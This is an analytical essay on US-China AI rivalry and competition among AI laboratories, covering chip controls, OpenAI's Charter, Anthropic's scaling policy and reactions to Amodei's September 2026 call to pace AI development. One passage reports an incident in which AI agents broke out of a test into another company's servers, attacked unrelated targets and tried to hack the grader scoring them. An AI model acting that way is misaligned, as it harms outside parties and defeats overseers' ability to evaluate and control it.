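Di Dongsheng, a professor at Renmin University in Beijing, thinks Americans are sincere but deluded. In a September 2025 essay, Di compares their approach to AI to the Daoist pursuit of immortality. Di says they expect a large model to suddenly become enlightened and godlike, so they hope to win the whole contest by getting there first and fear that China will beat them to it. Di likens Chinese AI to an experienced craftsman who keeps getting better at particular trades.

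Di expects the American investment frenzy to reach hysteria and then collapse between 2026 and 2030, and advises investors to hold gold, silver and cash in yuan. On this view, China does not need to match the American effort. Di would rather China spread cheap, open models through developing countries, even at a loss, and compares this to Mao's strategy of surrounding the cities from the countryside.

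Di frequently meets officials from the foreign ministry and the main economic planning agency, so these ideas have probably reached policymakers. Some of Di's evidence, such as companies finding that AI made programming less efficient, was out of date well before the end of 2026. The financial argument is harder to dismiss, because a bubble can burst even when the technology works, as Di recalls happening with the internet in 2001. For the same reason, a crash in the share prices of AI companies would not show that AGI was an illusion.

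### A sincere bid for dominance

Lu Chuanying, a professor at Tongji University in Shanghai, describes the United States as having deliberately pursued AGI for a decade. *A Comparative Study of the Divergent Paths to Artificial General Intelligence* (Lu, 2026) traces the effort from a 2016 Obama administration report to the Genesis Mission of November 2025, which brought the most advanced AI models into national scientific projects. In Lu's account, Washington relies on a few large companies to reach AGI and uses export controls to stay a technological generation ahead.

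This makes American policy look more consistent than it was. The 2016 report put general AI at least decades away, and Cai says AI was only one of several strategic technologies in Trump's first term. Lu may be making the same mistake as Americans who see the start of a drive for AGI in China's 2017 plan. Lu also writes that China's strategic documents do not explicitly use the concept of AGI, although the five-year plan adopted three months earlier contains the disputed Chinese term. According to ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, the five-year plan treats AGI and general-purpose large models as separate tracks, which suggests its drafters meant something more ambitious than chatbots.

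Chinese specialists also disagree about the American AI Action Plan of July 2025, "Winning the Race". Lu considers it part of the push for breakthroughs in frontier models. Cai emphasises its proposal to export American chips, models, applications and standards as a package, and sees the plan as a campaign to get them adopted worldwide. The Wire China supports Cai's view. In 2025, before Bessent's reported warning, it found the Trump administration more sceptical of AGI than its predecessor and more concerned with the global lead of American technology.

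Lu thinks China has chosen a different route to AGI and does not urge it to copy the American one. Two military writers, Rong and Hu (2025), come closer to arguing that China must keep up. In *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, they wrote in PLA Daily, the Chinese armed forces' newspaper, that guarding against "an adversary's AGI surprise strike" should be among the first concerns. They feared that AGI would favour the attacker so strongly that striking first would become the best defence. They mostly used the English abbreviation "AGI", so there is little doubt which technology they meant.

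Hu Xiaofeng and his co-author both taught at China's National Defense University, and Hu, a major general, designed the armed forces' first large computer war-gaming system. But their article appeared on page 7, in a forum where officers discuss future warfare. They warned that people could easily overestimate an adversary's AGI and that AI had to stay under human control. Chinese military writing then turned to more practical uses of AI. The article shows that respected military thinkers took AGI seriously, but not that their commanders had adopted a programme to build it.

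Qi Haotian of Peking University expects neither country to risk looking weak in military AI. Paraná calls the wider technological rivalry a kind of security dilemma, in which American restrictions encourage Chinese self-reliance, and Chinese progress then seems to justify more restrictions. In the Tsinghua collection, Qi rejects that term for the military competition, arguing that each side hopes the new technology will change the balance in its favour, not merely preserve what it has. This is the deterrence reading applied to both countries, and if Qi is right, reassurance alone would not end the competition.

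### Whether American pressure created Chinese ambition

The order of events does not support the claim, sometimes made by people who blame the race on Washington, that China would have had little interest in AGI if the United States had left it alone.

| Date | American moves | Chinese policy and funding |
|---|---|---|
| 2016–2017 | Obama administration's report on AI | Plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, with research on general AI |
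| 2018–2020 | Restrictions on Huawei; initiative to keep the lead in AI | Xi calls for disruptive breakthroughs; Beijing's AGI institute opens |
| October 2022 | Controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment | |
| Spring 2023 | | Politburo first mentions AGI |
| 2024 | Wider controls; commission proposes a "Manhattan Project" for AGI | |
| January–April 2025 | Stargate; licences required for the H20 chip | Bank of China's 1 trillion yuan programme; Xi urges the Politburo to "win the advantage" |
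| July–August 2025 | "Winning the Race"; H20 sales allowed again | "AI Plus" policy |
| December 2025–March 2026 | Approval of H200 sales | Five-year plan that mentions AGI |
| October–November 2026 | Ban on Chinese AI in civilian agencies; remote-access rule | Threat of countermeasures |

Five years before the chip controls, China already wanted to lead in AI, and by 2020 it was funding research on general intelligence at the Beijing institute. CSET's *China's Advanced AI Research*, published three months before the controls, surveyed Chinese work on several possible routes to general AI, including machines inspired by the brain.

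American pressure might still have made an existing ambition more urgent, but the dates don't show whether it did. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than two months after the October 2022 controls, so the Politburo may have been reacting to either when it mentioned AGI the next spring. Xi's call to "win the advantage" came in the same month as the H20 restrictions, but also three months after DeepSeek's success with R1. Either product could have impressed the Politburo without any pressure from Washington.

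The controls had a clearer effect on China's desire for independence. Williams (2025) describes Xi's technology drive as partly an effort to become self-sufficient in case of American restrictions. In Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Alvin Graylin argues that denying China chips speeds up work on Chinese substitutes. DeepSeek and Zhipu were already adapting models to Chinese chips. ChinaTalk attributes Chinese scientists' interest in robots and the physical world partly to limited computing power. American pressure may therefore have steered China away from an American-style race while making it more determined not to depend on American technology.

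### The case that the controls work anyway

Someone can accept that the controls provoke China and still defend them, because building AGI takes chips as well as determination. In January 2026 Lin Junyang, who led Alibaba's Qwen models, acknowledged that American laboratories had 10 to 100 times as much computing power as Chinese ones. This handicap will grow if the best models keep needing more chips. CSIS says the model behind ChatGPT needed about 25,000 chips in 2023 and cites estimates that the requirement could reach millions by 2030.

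The controls explain only part of the gap. Chan also blames a shortage of capital. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend a combined $650 billion in 2026, about 12 times Alibaba's three-year budget. Cai cites a Stanford estimate that private AI investment in the United States was about 23 times China's in 2025, though the figure leaves out Chinese government funds. Even with unlimited access to American chips, Chinese companies would probably have bought far fewer than American companies did.

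The controls have not stopped Chinese progress either. Cai points to Kimi K3, a Chinese model that came close enough to the frontier in 2026 to alarm Washington, though its developers admit that it is weaker than the best American models. The November rule is evidence that the earlier controls had gaps. It also suggests that, four years after the first controls, Chinese companies still needed American chips badly enough to rent them abroad. Data centres that were already serving these companies on a large scale have until mid-February 2027 to obtain a licence, so the rule's full effect is not yet visible.

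Cai expects American pressure to raise Chinese costs at first and then to encourage domestic substitutes. It might eventually produce a leap in capability, but it could also entrench the gap if Chinese companies duplicate one another's work. The controls may therefore slow China less over time, but Washington can't undo what Beijing has learned from them about the value of computing power. So the case for controls is strongest if AGI arrives within a few years, before China can make enough good chips of its own. Even then, the controls may do harm. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that the competition has delayed an international framework for AI safety.

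### What outsiders cannot know

China's leaders may agree with Di, with Lu or with neither. Editors at PLA Daily check that articles fit the Party's positions, so publication shows that an idea is acceptable in China but doesn't show that Xi holds it. The Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh found little evidence of a Chinese AGI effort directed from the top, but acknowledged that he had no visibility into the defence sector. Geopolitechs observes that because Chinese officials say so little, foreigners resort to guessing, and some guess that China is hiding its own Manhattan Project.

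Xi could also believe several of these things at once. He might regard American predictions as mostly hype but pay for research on AGI in case they come true. From outside, this research would look much like the early stages of a committed programme. Even the people running it might not know whether it was a precaution or a commitment, just as Biopreparat's managers did not know how Soviet leaders had reached their decision.

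## How AI companies react to one another's ambitions

AI companies, like governments, guess at their rivals' intentions, and OpenAI was founded partly because of such a guess. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that stopping humanity from developing AI was almost certainly impossible. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". The email, reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit.

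Altman reasoned like a player in the two-country game who is certain that the rival will race. He treated Google's course as fixed and did not ask in the email whether a new competitor would make Google go faster.

Google bought the British laboratory DeepMind in 2014. OpenAI founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever recalled fellow founder Elon Musk's concern that DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, "could create an AGI dictatorship", according to Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*. Musk was worried about who would control AGI, so a slower DeepMind would not have reassured him much. Sam Altman addressed the same worry in a November 2015 email, which OpenAI later published. He proposed bylaws for OpenAI requiring the board to approve the release of any technology that might endanger humanity.

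OpenAI's founders thought about how they would look to their rivals. Altman and Brockman meant to raise $100 million, but Musk wanted a bigger number "to avoid sounding hopeless relative to what Google or Facebook are spending". He suggested announcing $1 billion, and they did. Fortune (2024) reports that the nonprofit raised less than $45 million from Musk and a little over $90 million from everyone else. A competitor who believed OpenAI had $1 billion to spend would have badly overestimated its resources, though the announcement said OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction of the money in the next few years. DeepMind apparently took OpenAI seriously. Altman heard that it was about to make "massive counteroffers" to everyone OpenAI had hired.

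OpenAI in turn became the laboratory that others wanted to counterbalance. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and Musk, who had left OpenAI's board, founded xAI in 2023. The founders of both companies presented them as safer ways to build AI, but each new company also gave the existing ones another competitor to worry about.

### A promise to stop competing

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI said it was concerned that the last stage of AGI development would become a race without time for safety precautions. It said that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

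Under the Charter's clause, evidence that a rival is close to AGI would be a reason to stop, whereas in most of the models it is a reason to hurry. A leading rival that believed the promise could also have spent longer on testing, because it would have expected its closest pursuer to become an ally.

The weakness of the Charter's promise to step aside for a rival was that OpenAI would decide who qualified. The founders started OpenAI because they distrusted the laboratory most likely to build AGI first, and they would have had to call that same laboratory value-aligned in order to step aside for it. The promise also depended on a forecast of the rival's chances over the next two years, and a company that wants to continue can find a reason to put the odds at 45% instead of above 50%. The Charter left the details to "case-by-case agreements", and OpenAI never publicly invoked the promise.

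For some years OpenAI pointed to the clause as evidence of good faith. *Planning for AGI and beyond*, an essay by Altman that OpenAI published in 2023, lists it with the cap on investors' returns among the arrangements meant to keep the company's incentives sound. In April 2026 OpenAI published a new set of principles that left the clause out (Euronews, 2026). Earlier that month Altman had written that AGI has a "ring of power" quality that "makes people do crazy things", and that the only remedy was to share the technology so widely that nobody had the ring. This answers the fear of 2015 differently, because a company that means to prevent domination by spreading AGI has to stay in the competition, which OpenAI had offered in the Charter to leave.

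### Safety rules with a clause about rivals

Other commitments have come to depend on what competitors do. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the safeguards it requires before releasing dangerous models. Under the new text, OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards". It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause.

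Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it dropped a promise to pause as it released the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that under the first version, published in 2023, the company had promised to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. According to Semafor, one executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

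The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, in effect since 8 July 2026) argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It concedes that "this situation has not yet arisen" but calls it likely enough to prepare for. Anthropic therefore gave up an unconditional promise because of what it expected rivals to do.

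An appendix sets out what Anthropic still promises. In it, a "highly capable" model is one that could replace the company's researchers or would roughly double the pace of AI progress.

| What Anthropic believes about its rivals | What it promises for a highly capable model |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead" |
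| Strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make such an argument | To delay until it matches or exceeds their protections |
| A competitor may be close, and may be careless | No specific commitment to delay |

The appendix doesn't include the last row, which follows from the other two. It describes the most dangerous situation. This situation is probably also the most common, because both commitments require good evidence about every competitor. If Anthropic has five serious rivals and is 95% sure of each, independently, that it isn't close, then it is only 77% sure that none of them is close, which is hardly clear evidence.

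Anthropic can also loosen its standards if a competitor moves first. It may justify going ahead partly by arguing that its models add little to the dangers other companies' models already pose. It must then describe how its rivals compare and what benefits it sees in continuing. If the argument plays a major part in the decision, the board and a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, must approve it.

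The defence of such clauses is that an unconditional promise can backfire. If the most careful company drops out, it loses whatever influence it had over the less careful ones, which keep their customers and their plans. Anthropic also writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the appendix doesn't cover, but that is much weaker than a promise, and a competitor deciding whether to hold back will notice the difference.

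The first commitment may soon matter. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for automated research, "based on what we expect from future models". Zinner (2026) notes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company had just said its newest released model did not meet the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the outside evaluator METR said Anthropic might plausibly have crossed its early warning threshold by July, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe was still low. If a company and an evaluator with access to its private data can't be sure whether it has reached this point, its competitors have little chance of knowing.

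### What companies can see of one another

A company gets its clearest view of a rival by buying and testing the rival's products, but these lag behind what the rival has in house. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published figures on the company's progress in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), in reply to a similar disclosure by OpenAI. The figures include three models that Anthropic had never released, and 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) ("Anthropic makes a rare disclosure of its loss curves, revealing three powerful internal models") gives their scores on an index that combines many tests of ability.

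| Month in 2026 | Best new released model | Unreleased model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | 174.6 | 175.8 | 1.2 |
| September | 177.4 | 181.8 | 4.4 |
| November | 179.4 | 186.3 | 6.9 |

The model Anthropic released in November was weaker than what it already had in September, so a rival judging the company by that release would have underestimated it. Three pairs of numbers are too few to establish a trend, but there is reason to expect the gap between released and internal models to widen. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on 30 November the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could catch up. The pause also deprives competitors of their best source of information about Anthropic's progress.

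Computing power is the next most popular clue. Outsiders count chips and data centres, estimate how many operations it took to train a model, and infer how hard its maker is trying. These estimates have been misleading for Anthropic, whose co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December that people had generally put the computing power used to train its models too high. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) ("Anthropic says most of this year's Claude models took less than 10²⁶ FLOPs to train") reports that most of the models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, the threshold California's AI safety law uses to identify the most advanced models.

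"Most" leaves room for exceptions, and in a reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, the LessWrong commenter Vladimir Nesov points out that Anthropic's very largest models may have used more. Even so, a competitor that relied on the usual estimates would have overestimated how much Anthropic was spending on each model and underestimated how efficiently Anthropic trained them. Correcting both errors might not calm the competitor, because more companies can afford a frontier model if it costs less than everyone assumed. McCandlish conceded that Anthropic can't see other developers' training data either, though it believes that it trains more efficiently than they do.

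The companies have begun to publish another measure, pretraining loss, which records how badly a model predicts text before the later stages of training. It gives early warning of a strong model but is hard to compare across companies. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) says that OpenAI acknowledged this difficulty in its own proposal. Pretraining loss can also mislead within a single company. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower (better) loss than its o3 model, 0.876 against 0.902, yet 机器之心 reports that o3 scored 149 on the capability index and GPT-4.5 only 137, because o3 owed much of its ability to later training. Anthropic had no capability score for the unreleased model that OpenAI disclosed in November.

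Recruits also carry information between companies. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after hearing about it a few times. He calls this a "Race to the Top". His evidence is his own experience, and he has an obvious interest in the conclusion, but the mechanism is plausible. A company that has just lost a recruit over a practice will find the message harder to dismiss than a press release.

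A company could let outsiders check far more, but the information that would reassure a rival might also help that rival catch up. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators saw extensive private data. Anthropic then removed most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it was protecting information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes regular figures on how much AI research a company's AI does, how well people oversee that work and how the company divides its computing power. These figures would reveal more about a company's intentions than about its methods, so a company that fears being copied would risk less by sharing them.

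### How two careful companies could loosen their safeguards

In a hypothetical case, Company A has a rule like Anthropic's and has just built a model that can do most of its researchers' work. Company B, with a rule like OpenAI's, is a year behind. But B has announced that it will have such a model by spring, and outsiders overestimate its computing power. A can't rule out that B is close, so A's promise to delay doesn't apply. A argues that its model adds little to the risk that B is about to create, and releases the model.

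B now examines the release. A has kept the details of its best safeguards out of its public report, so B underestimates them and decides that the model lacks comparable protections. B's rule lets it relax its requirements as long as it stays more protective than A, so B cuts its testing short and launches months early. A takes the early launch as confirmation that B was close all along. Both companies have followed their published rules without lying.

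Misjudgement can keep lowering standards after that. Suppose companies A and B both have safeguards rated 80 out of 100. Each underestimates the other's by 10 points and aims to stay 4 points above what it thinks the other has. A sees 70 and relaxes to 74. B then sees 64 and relaxes to 68, after which A relaxes to 62. At every step, the company making the change believes it is the more careful of the two. If each underestimated the other by only 3 points, neither would relax, because this rule lowers standards only when the error is larger than the margin.

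OpenAI's conditions would help here. B would have to announce any adjustment, which gives A a chance to correct the mistake, and the word "may" means B doesn't have to adjust at all. The requirement to confirm the change is only as reliable as B's information about A. Companies can test the safeguards on a competitor's released product fairly well, but they know little about how the competitor controls a model that only its own staff use.

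It is safer for a company to overestimate its lead or a rival's safeguards than to underestimate them. A company that wrongly believed it was far ahead would delay unnecessarily and lose sales, and one that overestimated a rival's safeguards would tighten its own to match. Rules that tie a company's caution to its lead and its rival's safeguards therefore do the most damage between companies that think badly of each other, as OpenAI's founders did of Google.

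### When a rival's move changed a company's plans

Google is the usual example of a company pushed into racing by a rival. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and within about three weeks the New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red". Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, in February 2023 and merged its two main AI laboratories in April. It would surely have released a chatbot eventually. Its researchers had invented the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT, in 2017, and it had demonstrated a conversational model called LaMDA in 2021, but it worried that errors would damage its reputation. ChatGPT mainly changed how soon Google was willing to release something imperfect. ChatGPT also threatened Google's search business, so Google had reason to respond even if nobody there cared whether OpenAI was committed to AGI.

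Meta's turn to superintelligence in 2025 is harder to trace to any one rival. In June it paid about $14 billion for nearly half of the data company Scale AI, hired its chief executive, and set up Meta Superintelligence Labs with researchers recruited from OpenAI, Google and elsewhere. Disappointment with its own Llama 4 models that April probably mattered at least as much as anything a competitor had announced. Meta had already planned much of the spending. Mark Zuckerberg had declared general intelligence the company's goal in January 2024, and by the end of April 2025 it had raised its planned investment for the year to between $64 billion and $72 billion. The rush for talent was new, and it spread quickly. OpenAI began reviewing its researchers' pay to keep them.

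A company's move can also look like a reaction to a rival when it was already planned. After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, Altman said OpenAI would "pull up some releases". OpenAI launched o3-mini on January 31, but it had said in December that it expected to launch the model around the end of January.

### Whether profit is enough to explain the pace

These cases suggest a simpler explanation, that companies hurry because customers and investors reward whoever releases a better product first. A firm that thought AGI was a fantasy would still have had to respond to ChatGPT. Even Amodei says commercial competition is driving a "very real" race to the bottom. If commercial pressure were the only cause, learning that a rival had no interest in AGI would hardly slow a company down, since the rival would still be selling coding tools.

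The desire for profit explains the timing of products well, but it is a poor explanation for the founding of OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit with nothing to sell. OpenAI later sought profit partly because it believed Google was a strong rival. In an email about the company's funding, quoted by Fortune, Musk wrote, "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it." Donors were not going to supply that much, and in 2019 OpenAI created a profit-making arm.

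Beliefs about rivals matter even when companies have a commercial motive. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model care only about profit, yet over a range of risks, each races or holds back depending on what it expects the other to do. A real company deciding whether to test a model for another three months must also guess whether its rivals will use that time to take its customers. It might learn more about this from their sales plans than from their statements about AGI.

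## The September 2026 call to slow AI development and how rivals received it

On Saturday 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, whose company Anthropic was ahead of its competitors, called on AI companies to slow down. By Monday, the leaders of three other AI companies had agreed with him, President Trump had rejected the idea, and China's foreign ministry had complained of "fear-mongering".

### The employees' statement

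Amodei took his slogan from *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that employees of AI companies had published in July. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reported signatures from staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and the total later reached 1,171. The signers included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's Jared Kaplan. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research, but they weren't asking anyone to slow down yet. They believed that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacked the means to do it together.

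John Schulman of Thinking Machines signed because he thought the statement would help establish common knowledge that coordination might be needed. In a coordination game, common knowledge helps even if nobody changes course, because people who privately favour restraint can't act on it until they know others favour it too. But very few signers other than Amodei could set their own company's pace.

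### What Amodei asked for

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for wanting to slow AI development. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was an incident OpenAI disclosed in July, in which its models broke out of a test and into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company. Amodei described a swarm of agents that attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed members for the group and tried to hack the grader scoring their performance. The damage was minimal, but he feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, no better aligned, could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He added that milder incidents had happened at other companies, including his own.

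Amodei thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. By September 2026, he believed an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He wanted companies to take enough time to align and safeguard each model, with outsiders confirming that they had, but he did not want them to stop training models.

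He proposed three steps, which need not happen in strict order. First, every leading company would give outside evaluators, such as METR, employee-like access, much as bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks. Anthropic committed to this step immediately. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with their governments' help where the law made such agreements difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, to the extent that they could verify compliance.

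Amodei combined this plan with a tougher policy towards China. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) quotes him asking Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them. He also wanted a crackdown on smuggling and on remote access to data centres outside China. He expected these measures to widen America's lead "significantly over the next 3-5 years", according to Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026).

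For anyone who fears a Chinese lead in AI as much as Amodei does, the two policies complement each other. A country a year ahead can spend some months on caution without losing its lead, and one three years ahead can spend more. Chip controls would therefore give safety work the time it needs. But China would have to fall further behind so that America could be cautious.

### Who agreed, and what they had to gain

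Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk, whose rocket company SpaceX now also develops AI, and Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, quickly endorsed a slower pace, according to the New York Times (Isaac, *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*, 2026). Altman wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness" (ABC News, *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026). ABC News took this to mean that he had scaled back OpenAI's development, but it cites only his post as evidence. Fortune's *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026) reports that Altman wanted a coordinated slowdown and asked the US government to help arrange it.

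A company that would slow down if its rivals did has reason to endorse a joint slowdown, but so does a company that hopes its rivals will slow down first.

Amodei's critics pointed out that Anthropic had a lot to gain. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that the company was winning the commercial race, had just recorded two profitable quarters in a row, and was preparing to go public while telling investors that its potential market was worth $30 trillion. Karpf granted that Amodei's concern was genuine and agreed that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but he objected to the industry regulating itself. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya went further, accusing Amodei of wanting to stop open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic's hands.

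The critics had interests too. Palihapitiya invests in technology companies. Nvidia loses sales when Washington restricts chips, and its chief executive soon gave Trump a stage from which to attack the essay. A motive for making a claim doesn't make the claim false, but it does mean that Amodei's sincerity is easier to judge by what Anthropic gave up than by how worried he sounded.

### Trump's refusal and the "gift to China"

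Trump answered the next day that America was leading China and that "whoever wins AI, wins". On Monday he posted that the only guardrail the country needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He also phoned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who was on stage and put him on speakerphone. "Whatever Dario said this weekend won't stop our progress," Trump told the audience, and he said the fear that AI would take over was a "hoax".

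In terms of the simple two-country game, Trump was describing a prisoner's dilemma, so learning more about China's intentions would not have changed his choice. Any American reassurance to Beijing would then have to come from someone else, unless Trump changed his mind about the danger.

Others accepted that AI might be dangerous but thought a slowdown would help the wrong side. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sees two ways to win the race, reaching superintelligence first or owning the open models that everyone else builds on, and thinks the plan threatens both. Amodei wanted inspectors, tests before release and an owner able to withdraw a faulty model, but nobody can withdraw a model that the public has already downloaded. China already leads in open models, and users downloaded the Chinese Qwen models three billion times in six months.

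The argument about open models concerns release rules and would apply even if nobody slowed down. The argument about superintelligence depends on whether American companies would slow down before China agreed to. Amodei's plan allowed for this, since the companies could coordinate with each other while governments were still talking. He relied on chip controls to protect the American lead in the meantime, and Leavy could reasonably doubt that the controls would work.

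In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agreed with Amodei that America can't simply stop while China continues, but questioned how a small advantage in AI models would lead to military domination when factories, energy, minerals and alliances also matter. If AI did become powerful enough to outweigh those factors, Bauschard asked why anyone should assume that the United States would still control it. Katzke and Futerman make much the same argument about superintelligence. Bauschard also asked how China would react to the overwhelming American advantage that Amodei wanted. Beijing soon gave an early indication.

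### What Beijing objected to

At a press conference on Monday, China's foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. According to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026), he called on all parties to promote open and inclusive development of AI. He didn't mention chips or say whether China would ever consider slowing down.

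On the same Monday, Stan reported that China's commerce ministry had called Amodei's essay further proof that America was pursuing "technological hegemony". Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) quotes the ministry using nearly the same words on 9 September, three days before Amodei published the essay. The ministry was answering American accusations that Chinese companies were distilling American models, or training their own models on the outputs. Stan's report therefore seems to have presented an earlier remark as a reply to the essay, making the official response look sharper than it was. The ministry's remark shows that Chinese officials suspected Washington of seeking a monopoly in AI before the essay appeared.

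*Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026) quotes an editorial in the state-run Global Times that called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI. The newspaper counted 12 mentions of China in the essay and interviewed three specialists. Xiang Ligang, a technology policy commentator, found it contradictory to ask for China's cooperation while openly trying to slow China down. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University thought Amodei wanted to protect Anthropic from cheap Chinese open models. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher who once worked with Amodei, said an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure" once people believe its technology will decide the fate of nations, which raises its valuation.

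Global Times is a state newspaper and chose specialists who agreed with its editorial. But people with less reason to follow the official line reached similar conclusions. Shengyu Liu, an engineer at DeepSeek, compared Anthropic achieving advanced AI to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies, and wrote that he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to share the technology. Boris Babic of the University of Hong Kong told Fortune that the letter came "conveniently" as the gap between American and Chinese models was shrinking.

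China's leaders could share some of Amodei's fears and still reject his proposal. That same week Chen Yixin, who heads the Ministry of State Security, called for a system to prevent and manage AI risks, and said that AI threatened the Communist Party's control. In November *Qiushi* warned that AI might threaten human survival. Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows Chinese technology policy, told Fortune that Xi wanted a serious dialogue on the safety of frontier models, and that Chinese safety researchers were very concerned about loss of control.

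### Why an offer to slow down looked like a bid to stay ahead

A country that is behind has to consider where a slowdown would leave it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best American model has a capability of 100, the best Chinese model has 80, and each country gains 20 points a year. Slowing down would cut a country's gain to 10 points a year. If China slowed down and also faced tighter chip controls, it would gain only 5.

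| Arrangement | United States after three years | China after three years | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody slows down | 160 | 140 | 20 |
| Only the United States slows down | 130 | 140 | −10 |
| Both slow down equally | 130 | 110 | 20 |
| Both slow down, with tighter chip controls | 130 | 95 | 35 |
| Both stop at a ceiling of 130 | 130 | 130 | 0 |

The second row describes the gift to China that Leavy fears. Critics in Beijing read Amodei's essay as a case of the fourth row, and they had good reason to, because he had promised that the measures would widen the lead.

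Without the chip demand, the proposal would have matched the third row instead of the fourth. China would no longer fall further behind, but it would still be second, and at the slower pace it would take two years instead of one to reach America's current level. Amodei's essay would have invited this objection even without the passage on chips, because he wrote that coordinated pacing need not sacrifice "the United States' lead in AI". That would reassure American readers but worry Chinese ones.

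The last row is different because the ceiling limits how capable a model may be, not how fast it may improve. America reaches 130 after 18 months and waits, and China catches up a year later. Fudenberg and Koh model similar pacing, in which a leader waits at a safety threshold for its rival. Amodei proposed a "speed limit" to China, according to Fortune. A ceiling would be easier for China to accept, but the United States would have to give up the lead that Amodei considers essential.

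In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib (2026) agree that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. They want Washington to use the threat of throttling to win a mutual agreement. Beijing would have a reason to negotiate if it could get relief from this economic pressure by accepting verified limits. In his essay, by contrast, Amodei wanted to keep the chip controls while the two countries cooperated, so China would gain no chips by agreeing. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked what cooperation on frontier safety would look like if America was also restricting China's access to the computing power that frontier AI requires.

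There is some evidence that the chip demand made the reception worse. Altman called for a coordinated slowdown at almost the same time, and Fortune found that Amodei's letter drew a particularly polarised reaction. The comparison is rough because Altman wrote a social media post, while Amodei wrote a 3,800-word letter warning of the "grave danger" of a Chinese lead. Shultz (2026) notes in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* that Amodei also told CBS News he had "a hawkish position on China".

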